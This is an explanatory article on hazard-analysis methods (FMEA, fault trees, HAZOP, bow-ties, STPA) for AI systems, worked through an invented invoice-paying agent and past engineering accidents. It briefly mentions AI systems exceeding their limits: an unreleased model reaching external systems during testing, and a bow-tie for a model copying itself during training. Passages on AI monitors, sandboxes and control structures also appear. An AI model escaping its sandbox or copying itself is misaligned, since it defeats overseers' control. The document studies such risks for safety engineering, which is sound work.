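# Hazard analysis for AI systems: system-theoretic methods, layered models and the older alternatives

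## What is a hazard analysis, and what counts as the system when AI is involved?

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, carried out before it does. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have practised it for decades, and most of their tools are fifty to seventy years old, according to Nancy Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Researchers have only recently begun to use it on AI systems. A team of analysts agrees on the outcomes it wants to prevent, describes the system, works out how the system could get from normal operation to one of those outcomes, and turns the findings into design requirements, tests or things to monitor. Unlike accident investigators, who have wreckage to examine, the analysts have only a description of the system and some idea of how accidents happen, so a mistake in either will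 carry through the whole analysis.

### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

Industries use different words for the outcomes they want to prevent, including *accident*, *mishap* and *adverse event*. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one of the newer methods, uses *loss* for all of them. A loss is an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of sensitive information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives the example of a municipality that uses an algorithm to decide who is eligible for welfare, where a loss could be the wrongful denial of benefits.

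A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, where whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind direction and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the town's location, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. "Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is also a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not, because an airline cannot operate without it. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it names a part, and an analysis that begins with a list of parts tends to overlook problems that arise elsewhere.

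*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI agent that writes code inside a generic AI company. One of its eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This can happen without anything breaking, if the company installs a more capable model and leaves the safeguards as they were.

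The *system boundary* separates what the analysts can design or constrain from what they must take as given. At the nuclear plant, the wind is outside the boundary. The analysts choose where to draw it, and Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers have some control over. Carlucci and colleagues draw it at the edge of the company. If someone steals the company's model, they count the theft as a loss of intellectual property and assign the model's uncontrolled spread afterwards to the level above, society. They admit that this appears to understate the stakes, but they argue that mixing the two levels would make an analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on. That is a fair reason, but someone whose main concern is harm to the public has to draw the boundary further out and redo much of the work.

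### What the parts cannot tell you

Safety is an *emergent property*, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and nobody can determine it by examining any single part. Weight is different, because an engineer can find the weight of an aircraft by adding up the weights of its parts. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device and the ferries both worked, but the movement of the ferries caused the device to disable the parked cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

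A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, for example that an aircraft is fit for a certain kind of mission. Such an argument can go wrong if its writers look only for supporting evidence. Leveson cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which concluded that the people responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for unsafe features in its design. Hazard analysis begins by looking for unsafe features, and a good safety case draws on the results.

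*Model-focused evaluation* means testing an AI model's capabilities or behaviour apart from the organisation and software it will work in, for example by counting how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests from a standard list. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) class benchmark scores for fairness, robustness and alignment as properties of a component. They consider good scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

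### Three pictures of how accidents happen

Every method of hazard analysis assumes something about what an accident is, usually without stating it. Leveson (2004) warned that this assumption can act as a filter, so that analysts consider only the events and conditions that fit it.

The oldest accident model is a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Each event causes the next, so engineers can prevent the injury by removing an event or putting a barrier between two of them. If they know how often each failure occurs, they can also calculate the probability of the whole chain. In the 1930s Heinrich drew the idea as a row of five dominoes, most of which stood for the faults and unsafe acts of an individual worker. The model suits software less well than it suits corroding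 tanks and worn bearings, because the probability calculation requires failures that occur at random with a known frequency, and a program with a design error will make the same error every time the same conditions recur.

James Reason's Swiss cheese model, from 1990, represents a series of defences as slices of cheese. Each slice has holes that open, close and shift, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the front line, and others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor training or a shortage of staff, which managers created long before. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, value the model for moving attention from the worker to the organisation. They are more doubtful about the natural remedy, which is to add another slice. A radiotherapy clinic can have a second physicist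 check every treatment plan, but if the clinic is too busy, both physicists are short of time and may miss the same item.

In the remaining picture, accidents come from inadequate control. Jens Rasmussen proposed a version in 1997, and Leveson proposed another, called STAMP, in 2004. A controller is someone or something that has to keep a process within safe limits. According to Wong and Pawlicki, it needs a goal, the power to change the state of the process, a reasonably accurate model of the process, and a way to find out what state the process is in. If any of these is missing, control becomes inadequate and an accident can follow. The same holds at every level, from a machine operator up to a government regulator. Unlike a row of dominoes, this picture can also include causes that run in a circle. For example, staff on a ward commit an unsafe act partly because the department's procedure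 is flawed, and the procedure stays flawed partly because staff do not report such acts.

Leveson and Thomas treat the domino and Swiss cheese models as essentially the same and say that the control model includes both, so a method built on it can find everything the older methods find. That may be true of the models, but only comparisons between methods can show whether a team of analysts with a deadline also finds everything.

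### A rocket lost with every part working to specification

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was its backup. They had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

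Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off. It had no purpose in flight but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because on Ariane 4 this had let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 built up much more horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4 did. A number that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value that the 16-bit integer meant to store it could hold, and the program raised an error. The specification required a unit that met any such error to report a failure and shut down its processor. The standby unit did so, and the active unit did the same for the same reason in the next data cycle, which lasted 72 milliseconds. The active unit then sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern, which the computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to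 their limits, the rocket turned too steeply into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system went off as designed.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they were under pressure to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin. That was true for Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since the twin unit is probably fine. Here both units had the same design error, so both shut down even though their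 hardware was healthy.

A navigation unit that stops in mid-flight has failed in the ordinary sense of the word, and the Inquiry Board attributes the loss to "specification and design errors" in the software. But each unit did what its specification required, and the specification did not fit the rocket. Testing a unit against that specification could only have confirmed that it was in order.

Leveson and Thomas offer the Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, as another case of this kind, but it is a weaker example. Its landing legs probably produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, causing the software to cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found that the programmers had not properly implemented the logic meant to ignore early signals, which by most standards is a faulty part. The lander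 sent no data during its descent, so the Board could not rule out other causes. The report also suggests that the older methods can identify hazards involving software. Before the landing, a team had drawn up a fault tree (a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes) that included the premature touchdown signal. The team set the concern aside because the contractor's account of the software design and testing sounded satisfactory.

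### Why the system is more than the model

The Ariane Board saw a "definite risk" in treating the navigation unit as proven because it had passed tests on its own or had flown on Ariane 4. Kroll and colleagues describe Boeing making a similar argument to regulators about a 737 MAX subsystem that had performed well in a military tanker. It is easy to make the same mistake with an AI model's benchmark score, and perhaps easier, since the same model may go into thousands of different products.

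A language model alone takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a program that lets the model choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment system. The same model can do more or less harm depending on the agent's tools, memory, instructions, human reviewers and policies. If the agent can make payments, a wrong answer can move money instead of only appearing on a screen. If it has a memory, an error it stores today can affect what it does next month. Its instructions specify what it should do when it is unsure, and human reviewers may or may not have the time and information to catch its mistakes. Policies determine which actions need approval, who may change the instructions and how much one reviewer has to check in a day.

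Carlucci and colleagues show how much of a real deployment lies outside the model. Their description of the AI company has fifteen controllers. Five are other AI systems, such as monitors and an automated code reviewer, four are pieces of infrastructure, and six are human roles, from the person who approves commands to an executive safety officer. The coding agent is among the things these fifteen control. One piece of infrastructure is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can do whatever it attempts. When an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal testing in 2026, the company's response included tighter sandboxing, network access and permissions (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026), all of which are changes to the model's surroundings.

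In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) says that a well-performing model is neither sufficient for safety nor always necessary. A mediocre translation model, for example, does little damage if a competent translator reads every line before anyone relies on it. Model-focused evaluation is still needed, because nobody can tell whether the safeguards match a model's capabilities without measuring those capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues present their methods as a complement to such tests.

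How far the system extends is less settled. Kroll and colleagues include procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs and even political-economic forces, because harm reaches people through all of these. Leveson and Thomas include only what the designers have some control over, which would exclude much of that list. Their test seems more useful for a hazard analysis, provided that the analysts record the outside forces as conditions the system has to withstand. In the 737 MAX crashes, which Dobbe also discusses, competition from Airbus would be an outside condition, while Boeing's decision to give in to it and the company's culture of concealment would be part of the system.

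### An invented example: the agent that pays invoices

The following case is invented, including every figure in it. It gives the different methods the same thing to work on.

A firm makes 200,000 payments a year. An AI agent reads each incoming invoice and proposes a payment. In 1 case in 100, it misreads the payee, the person or company the firm should pay. Each proposal then goes through a software fraud filter, a clerk and finally a name check at the bank. Each of these checks misses 10% of the agent's payee errors. A finance manager sets the thresholds, such as how suspicious a payment must look before the filter stops it. The agent also updates the firm's list of suppliers, which the filter, the clerk and the name check all consult.

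The loss is money paid to someone the firm does not owe and never recovered. The hazard is an approved payment that names the wrong payee. This leads to a loss if the recipient is a fraudster, but an honest recipient may return the money. The agent, the filter, the clerk, the manager and the supplier list are inside the system boundary. The bank is on the boundary because the firm can decide how to respond to an alarm from the bank's name check but cannot redesign the check.

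## How do failure modes analysis, fault trees, HAZOP and bow-ties look for hazards?

The firm with the invoice agent could use any of four long-established methods, each with a different starting point. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with a part and ask what follows if it fails. In a fault tree, they start with the unwanted event and work back to its causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they take one step of a process and ask how it could depart from what its designers intended. In a bow-tie, they put the unwanted event in the middle and work outwards to its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

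### FMEA

Engineers usually trace FMEA to a 1949 US military procedure, and they later used it on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out seven steps. The team lists the functions of a part, or the steps of a process, and then the ways each could go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the cause and the existing controls, and scores them from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection respectively. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, then recommends actions, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

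On the usual detection scale, 10 marks a failure that is almost impossible to notice in time. Rismani and colleagues print this scale in reverse, which would push the most noticeable failures to the top of the list.

Part of the worksheet for the invoice agent might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
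| Agent replaces a large supplier's bank details with a fraudster's | The firm loses a six-figure sum | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| Agent misreads the payee on a small invoice | A small sum goes to the wrong firm, which probably returns it | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Agent files an invoice in the wrong queue | The firm pays late and owes a small fee | 2 | 10 | 3 | 60 |

All three failures score 60, although the first could cost the firm thousands of times as much as the last. This can happen because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, and multiplying the scores treats it as five times as bad. Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations come to 60. A team can limit the problem by first dealing with every failure rated 9 or 10 for severity,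 whatever its product.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts the ranking to deployed AI agents. Monitoring software can flag more failures than people have time to review, so a score based on severity, probability and exposure determines which ones they see first. Exposure replaces detection, presumably because the monitor has already detected the failure.

FMEA is harder to apply to the inside of an AI model. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds less favourably to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted they could name them all. One research scientist said that a large model has no clear boundaries between its functions, so there are no parts to list. The invoice agent presents the same difficulty,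 because no identifiable component of a language model is dedicated to reading payees. The firm can still list the steps of the payment process and treat the model as a single part.

The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) notes that an FMEA covers one fault at a time and leaves out combinations. This is a further limit for any system with backups. An analyst can record on the worksheet that three checks are there to catch a misread payee, but doesn't have to work out what happens when all three miss the same error.

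### Fault trees

Fault trees look for combinations of failures. They came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that an early calculation for the Apollo project put the probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back so low that NASA avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on FMEA and other methods that didn't use probabilities. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic assessment sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981, after a review group advised it to use fault trees more widely.

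Analysts do most of the work before drawing the fault tree, when they settle the purpose of the analysis, the unwanted event at the top of the tree, which failures to include, how much detail they want and how to name things. Then they construct the tree, evaluate it and present the results. They are supposed to work down the tree in small steps, looking only for the immediate cause each time, because jumping to a more distant cause can make them miss a fault in between.

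AND gates and OR gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while any one of them is enough for an OR gate. If the top event is "the firm pays the wrong payee", the gate is AND, because the agent must misread the payee and the filter, the clerk and the bank's name check must all miss the error. The gate is OR if the top event is "a supplier goes unpaid", because any one of the checks can wrongly stop a good payment. Adding a fourth check would therefore make wrong payments rarer and unpaid suppliers more common.

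The evaluation produces a list of minimal cut sets, which *An introduction to fault tree analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of basic events that result in the top event. The tree for wrong payments has one minimal cut set with four members, the misreading and the three misses, and the wrong payment happens only if all four occur. If the firm also let clerks type in urgent payments by hand, with only the bank's check behind them, the tree would have a second cut set with two members, the clerk's typing error and the bank's miss. The analysts would want to look at that one first because fewer things have to go wrong.

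With probabilities for the basic events, the analysts can calculate the probability of the top event. If the three checks are independent of one another, the probabilities under the AND gate multiply:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

That is 1 wrong payment in 100,000, or 2 a year among the firm's 200,000 payments.

The estimate of 2 a year holds only if a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. A common cause, one condition that defeats several safeguards at once, breaks this assumption. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that a crew installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. They warn that leaving out common causes can make the top event look much less likely than it is. They explain how to include common causes, but analysts have to identify them first. In the invoice example, the filter, the clerk and the name check all consult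 the same supplier list. If the list contains the wrong bank details, all three checks fail together and the estimate no longer holds. An analyst can add this event to the tree only if they know about the shared list, and the tree will look complete without it.

### HAZOP

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues credit HAZOP to H. Lawley, who described it in 1974 for the chemical industry. A team that knows the plant well divides it into elements, called nodes, and chooses the attributes that matter at each, such as flow or temperature. The team then combines each attribute with a fixed set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "other than". This produces deviations from the design, such as "no flow" and "more flow". For every deviation that could do harm, the team records the causes, consequences and possible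 remedies.

In the invoice example, one node could be the step where the agent updates the supplier list. With "no", the agent fails to update an entry after a supplier changes banks, perhaps because the supplier's notice was a scanned letter it could not read. The payment bounces and the supplier waits for its money. With "more", the agent changes more entries than it should. Two suppliers have nearly the same name, so it overwrites both entries, and one supplier receives the other's money.

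With the guide word "other than", the team finds a worse error. The agent enters bank details that are not the supplier's, because a fraudster has sent a convincing letter about a new account. The filter, the clerk and the name check would all miss the error, because each would compare the payment with the altered list and find a match. The clerk could prevent this by telephoning the supplier, on a number from the original contract, before any new details take effect. The team has used the guide word to find a common cause that the people drawing the fault tree had to know about in advance. It might well have missed that cause if it had applied the guide words only to the payment steps and not to the list itself.

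### HILLS: a HAZOP for machine learning

Guide words written for pipes and tanks fit training data poorly, and a system with machine learning has many more places where something can deviate. Qi and colleagues address both problems with a method called HILLS, which divides the system into three levels. The system level contains the hardware, the users and the flow of data, and the team analyses it much like a chemical plant. The lifecycle level covers collecting and labelling data, choosing the training settings, and deploying the model. The inner level covers the model's layers, or blocks of layers if there are many. Since a deviation at the lower two levels cannot hurt anyone directly, the team records it as a latent hazard.

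Some guide words take on new meanings, such as "less" for too little data and "part of" for an incomplete definition or setting. The new words include "wrong", "invalid", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

The case study concerns an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it by itself. A camera feeds an image-recognition model, and the vehicle uses the model's output to locate the dock and plan a path. At the system level, "no action" in the link between camera and model leads to an erratic trajectory, because the vehicle is not correcting its course as the current pushes it. The suggested remedies include an acoustic guidance system as a second source of information. The team also finds at this level that the model may misclassify what the camera sees, but cannot examine why. At the lifecycle level, the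 team finds that people may have mislabeled the training images, and suggests checking the labels. At the inner level, it finds other possible causes, such as unsuitable settings in the layers that extract features from the image.

The method can produce entries about training and model design that a HAZOP of the vehicle's equipment would probably leave out. Qi and colleagues did not have a second team analyse the same vehicle with an ordinary HAZOP, so the extra value of the three levels is only a reasonable guess. The links between levels are also weak. The method treats a shared guide word, such as "no" in "no localisation" at one level and "no action" at another, as a hint that two deviations are connected. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only when the experts happen to choose the same words. They sketch a network of probabilities as an alternative, but its numbers are only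 illustrative.

### Bow-ties

The origin of the bow-tie is obscure, but the usual account places it at the chemical company ICI in the late 1970s and credits Shell with spreading it after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) explains the steps. Analysts write an undesired event in the centre of the page, list its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and draw lines connecting them to the event. On each line to the left they mark preventive controls, which should stop that cause from producing the event. On the lines to the right they mark reactive controls, which should limit the damage. Fuller versions add escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control.

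For the firm, the event in the centre is an approved payment that names the wrong payee. The causes on the left include a misread invoice and a forged one, with the fraud filter and the clerk as preventive controls. The consequences on the right are that a fraudster keeps the money or the real supplier goes unpaid. The bank's name check and a procedure for recalling payments also go on the right, because they come after approval. An escalation factor for the clerk might be the last day of the month, when hundreds of proposals arrive at once. The diagram fits on one page, and the finance manager can read it in a minute. But each control sits on its own line, so the diagram doesn't show that three of them use the same list unless somebody adds the list as an escalation factor for all three.

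Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. They began with more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and kept ten, including the bow-tie. They suggest using it for an event such as a model copying itself during training. The left side of the diagram would show physical isolation and approval by several people, and the right side would show automatic detection of copies.

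They left out FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees because they see these as traditional tools for hardware reliability that may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. This is a little inconsistent, since they describe the left half of a bow-tie as a fault tree and also criticise the bow-tie for ignoring interactions between causes and controls. They keep the bow-tie because it directs attention to controls and takes little time. They recommend starting with it and moving to STPA, the newer control-based method, for complicated issues.

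They also wrote that companies should reconsider these tools if hardware became more critical, for instance if one AI system had to control another, dangerous one. The AI company that Carlucci and colleagues describe uses AI monitors to oversee its coding agent, so the case for leaving these tools out is weaker than it was in 2023.

### Putting numbers on the misuse of AI

Fault trees and their relatives have a recent descendant in the study of people who use AI to do harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, four factors determine the expected harm per year:

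number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI lets each group make 30 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the total rises to $24 million.

The work has six steps. The researchers first choose representative scenarios, then use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to break each attack into stages, such as gaining access or stealing data. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds. A stage may involve several techniques, which the researchers combine in one of three ways. Suppose a stage has two techniques, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that the stage succeeds is 9% if the attacker needs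 both, 51% if the attacker can try both and needs only one, and 30% if there is time to try only one.

In the third step, they use police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate a baseline, which is the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI. Then they pick AI benchmarks that can serve as evidence of how useful a model is to an attacker, in this case Cybench and BountyBench, which each contain 40 hacking tasks. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

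The final step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes.

This takes a great deal of data, and much of it does not exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fills such gaps with expert judgement, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent and much-discussed failure. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts make estimates for one of the nine scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and one human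 expert checked for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models came close to the humans on probabilities, but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were more confident. There was no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people), so the researchers had to infer an AI's skill at it from its performance on hacking tasks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, which seems right. Comparisons within a model, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most, are more useful because a defender can act on them even if the dollar figures are far off. Cyberattacks are also a favourable case for this kind of estimate because there are years of recorded incidents. *Scalable Delphi*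 (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for expert panels, counts cyber offence among the most developed areas of an emerging field.

### Why engineers keep using these methods

People who use these methods never have the time or money to fix everything, and an FMEA gives them an order in which to work, even if a rough one. Probabilities let them compare two designs or estimate how much a new safeguard reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues point out that most AI companies cannot currently make that estimate, because their safety frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities without estimating the risk itself. They add that a published number, even a doubtful one, lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

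Familiarity also matters. Many of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed already knew something like FMEA but found parts of STPA unfamiliar, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before investing in it.

Regulators have also accepted the older methods for decades. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US rule for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires employers to analyze hazards using one or more suitable methods. It lists HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree analysis, and also allows "an appropriate equivalent methodology". An employer that chooses a newer method may have to argue that it is equivalent to the listed ones.

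### When every part works as designed

Leveson argues that all these methods rest on an outdated idea of how accidents happen, and that analysts who use them will miss harm caused by interactions between working parts. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Liquid rose too high in a neighbouring vessel, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, the plant's exhaust burner, to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The automatic system and the relief valves both worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

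An FMEA has little to offer here because it begins with a failure. The objection applies less to fault trees. Under Stamatelatos and colleagues' "No Miracles Rule", analysts must assume that a part works normally if its normal working would help the fault spread. They also distinguish faults in a component from faults in the state of the system. If a pump starts at the wrong moment because someone has switched on the power, the fault is in the state of the system, and the pump itself is working properly. A fault tree for Moerdijk could therefore have included the closing of the outlet without any failed part on that branch. Leveson concedes that HAZOP deals with deviations and not only with failures, although she cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant in which a HAZOP team still missed hazards of this kind.

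The reply shows that these interactions can go into a fault tree or a HAZOP worksheet, but not that a team will think of them. At Moerdijk, a team might not have done so because everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. A HAZOP team could have raised the matter by applying "other than" to the catalyst's composition, provided that someone in the room knew it had changed.

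## How does STPA find hazards when no part has failed?

During the restart at Moerdijk, the operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot. In the 2026 paper that describes the accident, Leveson explains why this seemed reasonable to them. They had no training in starting up the plant, expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Their instruments did not show how fast its temperature was rising. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such gaps between what a process is doing and the model of it that a person or program relies on. It is based on STAMP, Leveson's account of accidents as the result of inadequate control.

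### Safety as a control problem

Under STAMP, a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within limits called safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a tank or a minimum distance between aircraft. Something has to enforce these constraints. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each schedule might be sensible by itself, but too many flights could arrive in Chicago at 5 pm. Air traffic control keeps the aircraft apart, even if some airlines would prefer a different schedule.

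The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends a control action to the process it controls, and feedback from the process shows the controller what happened. The controller chooses its next action by applying rules or judgement to its process model, which is the information it holds about the process, such as a person's beliefs or the stored values a program acts on. If the process model is wrong, the controller can do harm by choosing an action that would be right if the process model were accurate.

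In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not register the landing. In the software's process model, the aircraft was still flying, so the software kept the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, from deploying. The pilots' process model was also wrong. They assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and called for high engine power to stop quickly, which pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

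Missing feedback can also cause trouble. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. A change to the simulator's software would give them the signal they were waiting for, whereas stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom.

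Control loops also form a hierarchy, because most controllers answer to another controller. At Moerdijk, an automated system controlled the reactor, operators supervised the system, managers assigned and trained the operators, and Dutch regulators oversaw the company. The upper levels also had poor feedback. Inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. Analysts can therefore examine a regulator in the same way as a valve controller. They do not assume that people follow instructions, since a pilot, for example, may refuse one from air traffic control, sometimes for good reason.

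### The four steps, applied to the invoice agent

In the first step, the analysts define the losses, the hazards and the system boundary, all of which the invoice firm has already settled. The analysts then turn the hazard, an approved payment that names the wrong payee, into a constraint that an approved payment must name the payee the firm owes. They add a second constraint that if a payment does name the wrong payee, the firm must discover it in time to recall the money. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list makes it harder to notice what is missing.

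The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with each controller above the things it controls. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. In the invoice firm, the finance manager is at the top and sets the thresholds. The clerk approves or rejects the agent's proposals and also reviews payments the fraud filter stopped. For each controller, the analysts ask what it needs to know and how it finds out. The clerk needs to know who owns the account on a proposal, and finds out from the supplier list. The manager needs to know how many wrong payments get through, and finds out when suppliers complain, perhaps weeks later.

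In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, is taken in the wrong circumstances or amount, comes too early, too late or out of order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. The analysts have to record the circumstances with each unsafe action, because braking, for instance, is dangerous during take-off but essential after landing.

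The table below covers two control actions. Raising the approval threshold lets more payments past the filter.

| Type | Manager raises the approval threshold | Clerk approves payment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Manager leaves it alone while the filter is stopping so many good payments that suppliers go unpaid | Clerk does not approve a correct payment that is due today |
| Wrong | Manager raises it while forged invoices are arriving | Clerk approves a payment that names the wrong payee |
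| Mistimed | Manager raises it before anyone has tried the new setting on past payments | Clerk approves a payment before the supplier has confirmed its new bank details |
| Wrong duration | Manager raises it for the month-end rush and leaves it there | Not applicable, because an approval is a single act |

Both entries in the first row lead to unpaid suppliers, which is not on the firm's list of hazards. When this happens, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider adding a hazard. Here the new hazard would be "a payment the firm owes is overdue". Without it, the firm could satisfy the analysis by stopping every payment.

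STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe control action whether or not a safeguard exists. The clerk's approval of a wrong payee therefore stays in the table even though the bank's name check might catch the error. Leveson and Thomas also describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete". That may be true of the categories, but a team can still fail to think of circumstances that belong in one of them.

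The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or why a correct one might have no effect. Suppose the clerk correctly rejects a payment, but the agent receives no record of the rejection. It proposes the payment again the next morning, a colleague approves it, and the firm loses the money. A scenario has to describe the whole sequence of events. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts who only list single causes, such as "sensor failure", have returned to something like an FMEA.

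### A wrong entry that every check accepts

To explain why the clerk might approve a payment to the wrong payee, the analysts ask what the clerk would have to believe. The clerk would have to believe that the account belongs to the supplier, and that belief comes from the supplier list, which the agent updates. If the agent puts the wrong account on the list, the clerk could therefore approve the payment.

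A supplier's invoice shows the supplier's bank details and, further down, those of its haulier. The agent picks the haulier's account. Since this differs from the account on file, the agent updates the supplier list and proposes a payment. The filter, the clerk and the name check all find a match on the list, and the manager sees no alarms. Later payments to this supplier also go to the haulier until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

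The agent made a mistake, but the filter, the clerk and the name check all worked as the firm intended. Tests of each check would probably have found nothing wrong, because the testers would have used a correct list. The flaw is in the control structure, where the controllers supervise the agent using information that the agent supplies.

A HAZOP team can find the same weak point if it chooses to examine the supplier list. STPA analysts find it by tracing the clerk's belief to its source, so they do not have to suspect the list beforehand. However, they need to know that the agent can change the list. If their diagram has no arrow from the agent to the list, they could miss the scenario too.

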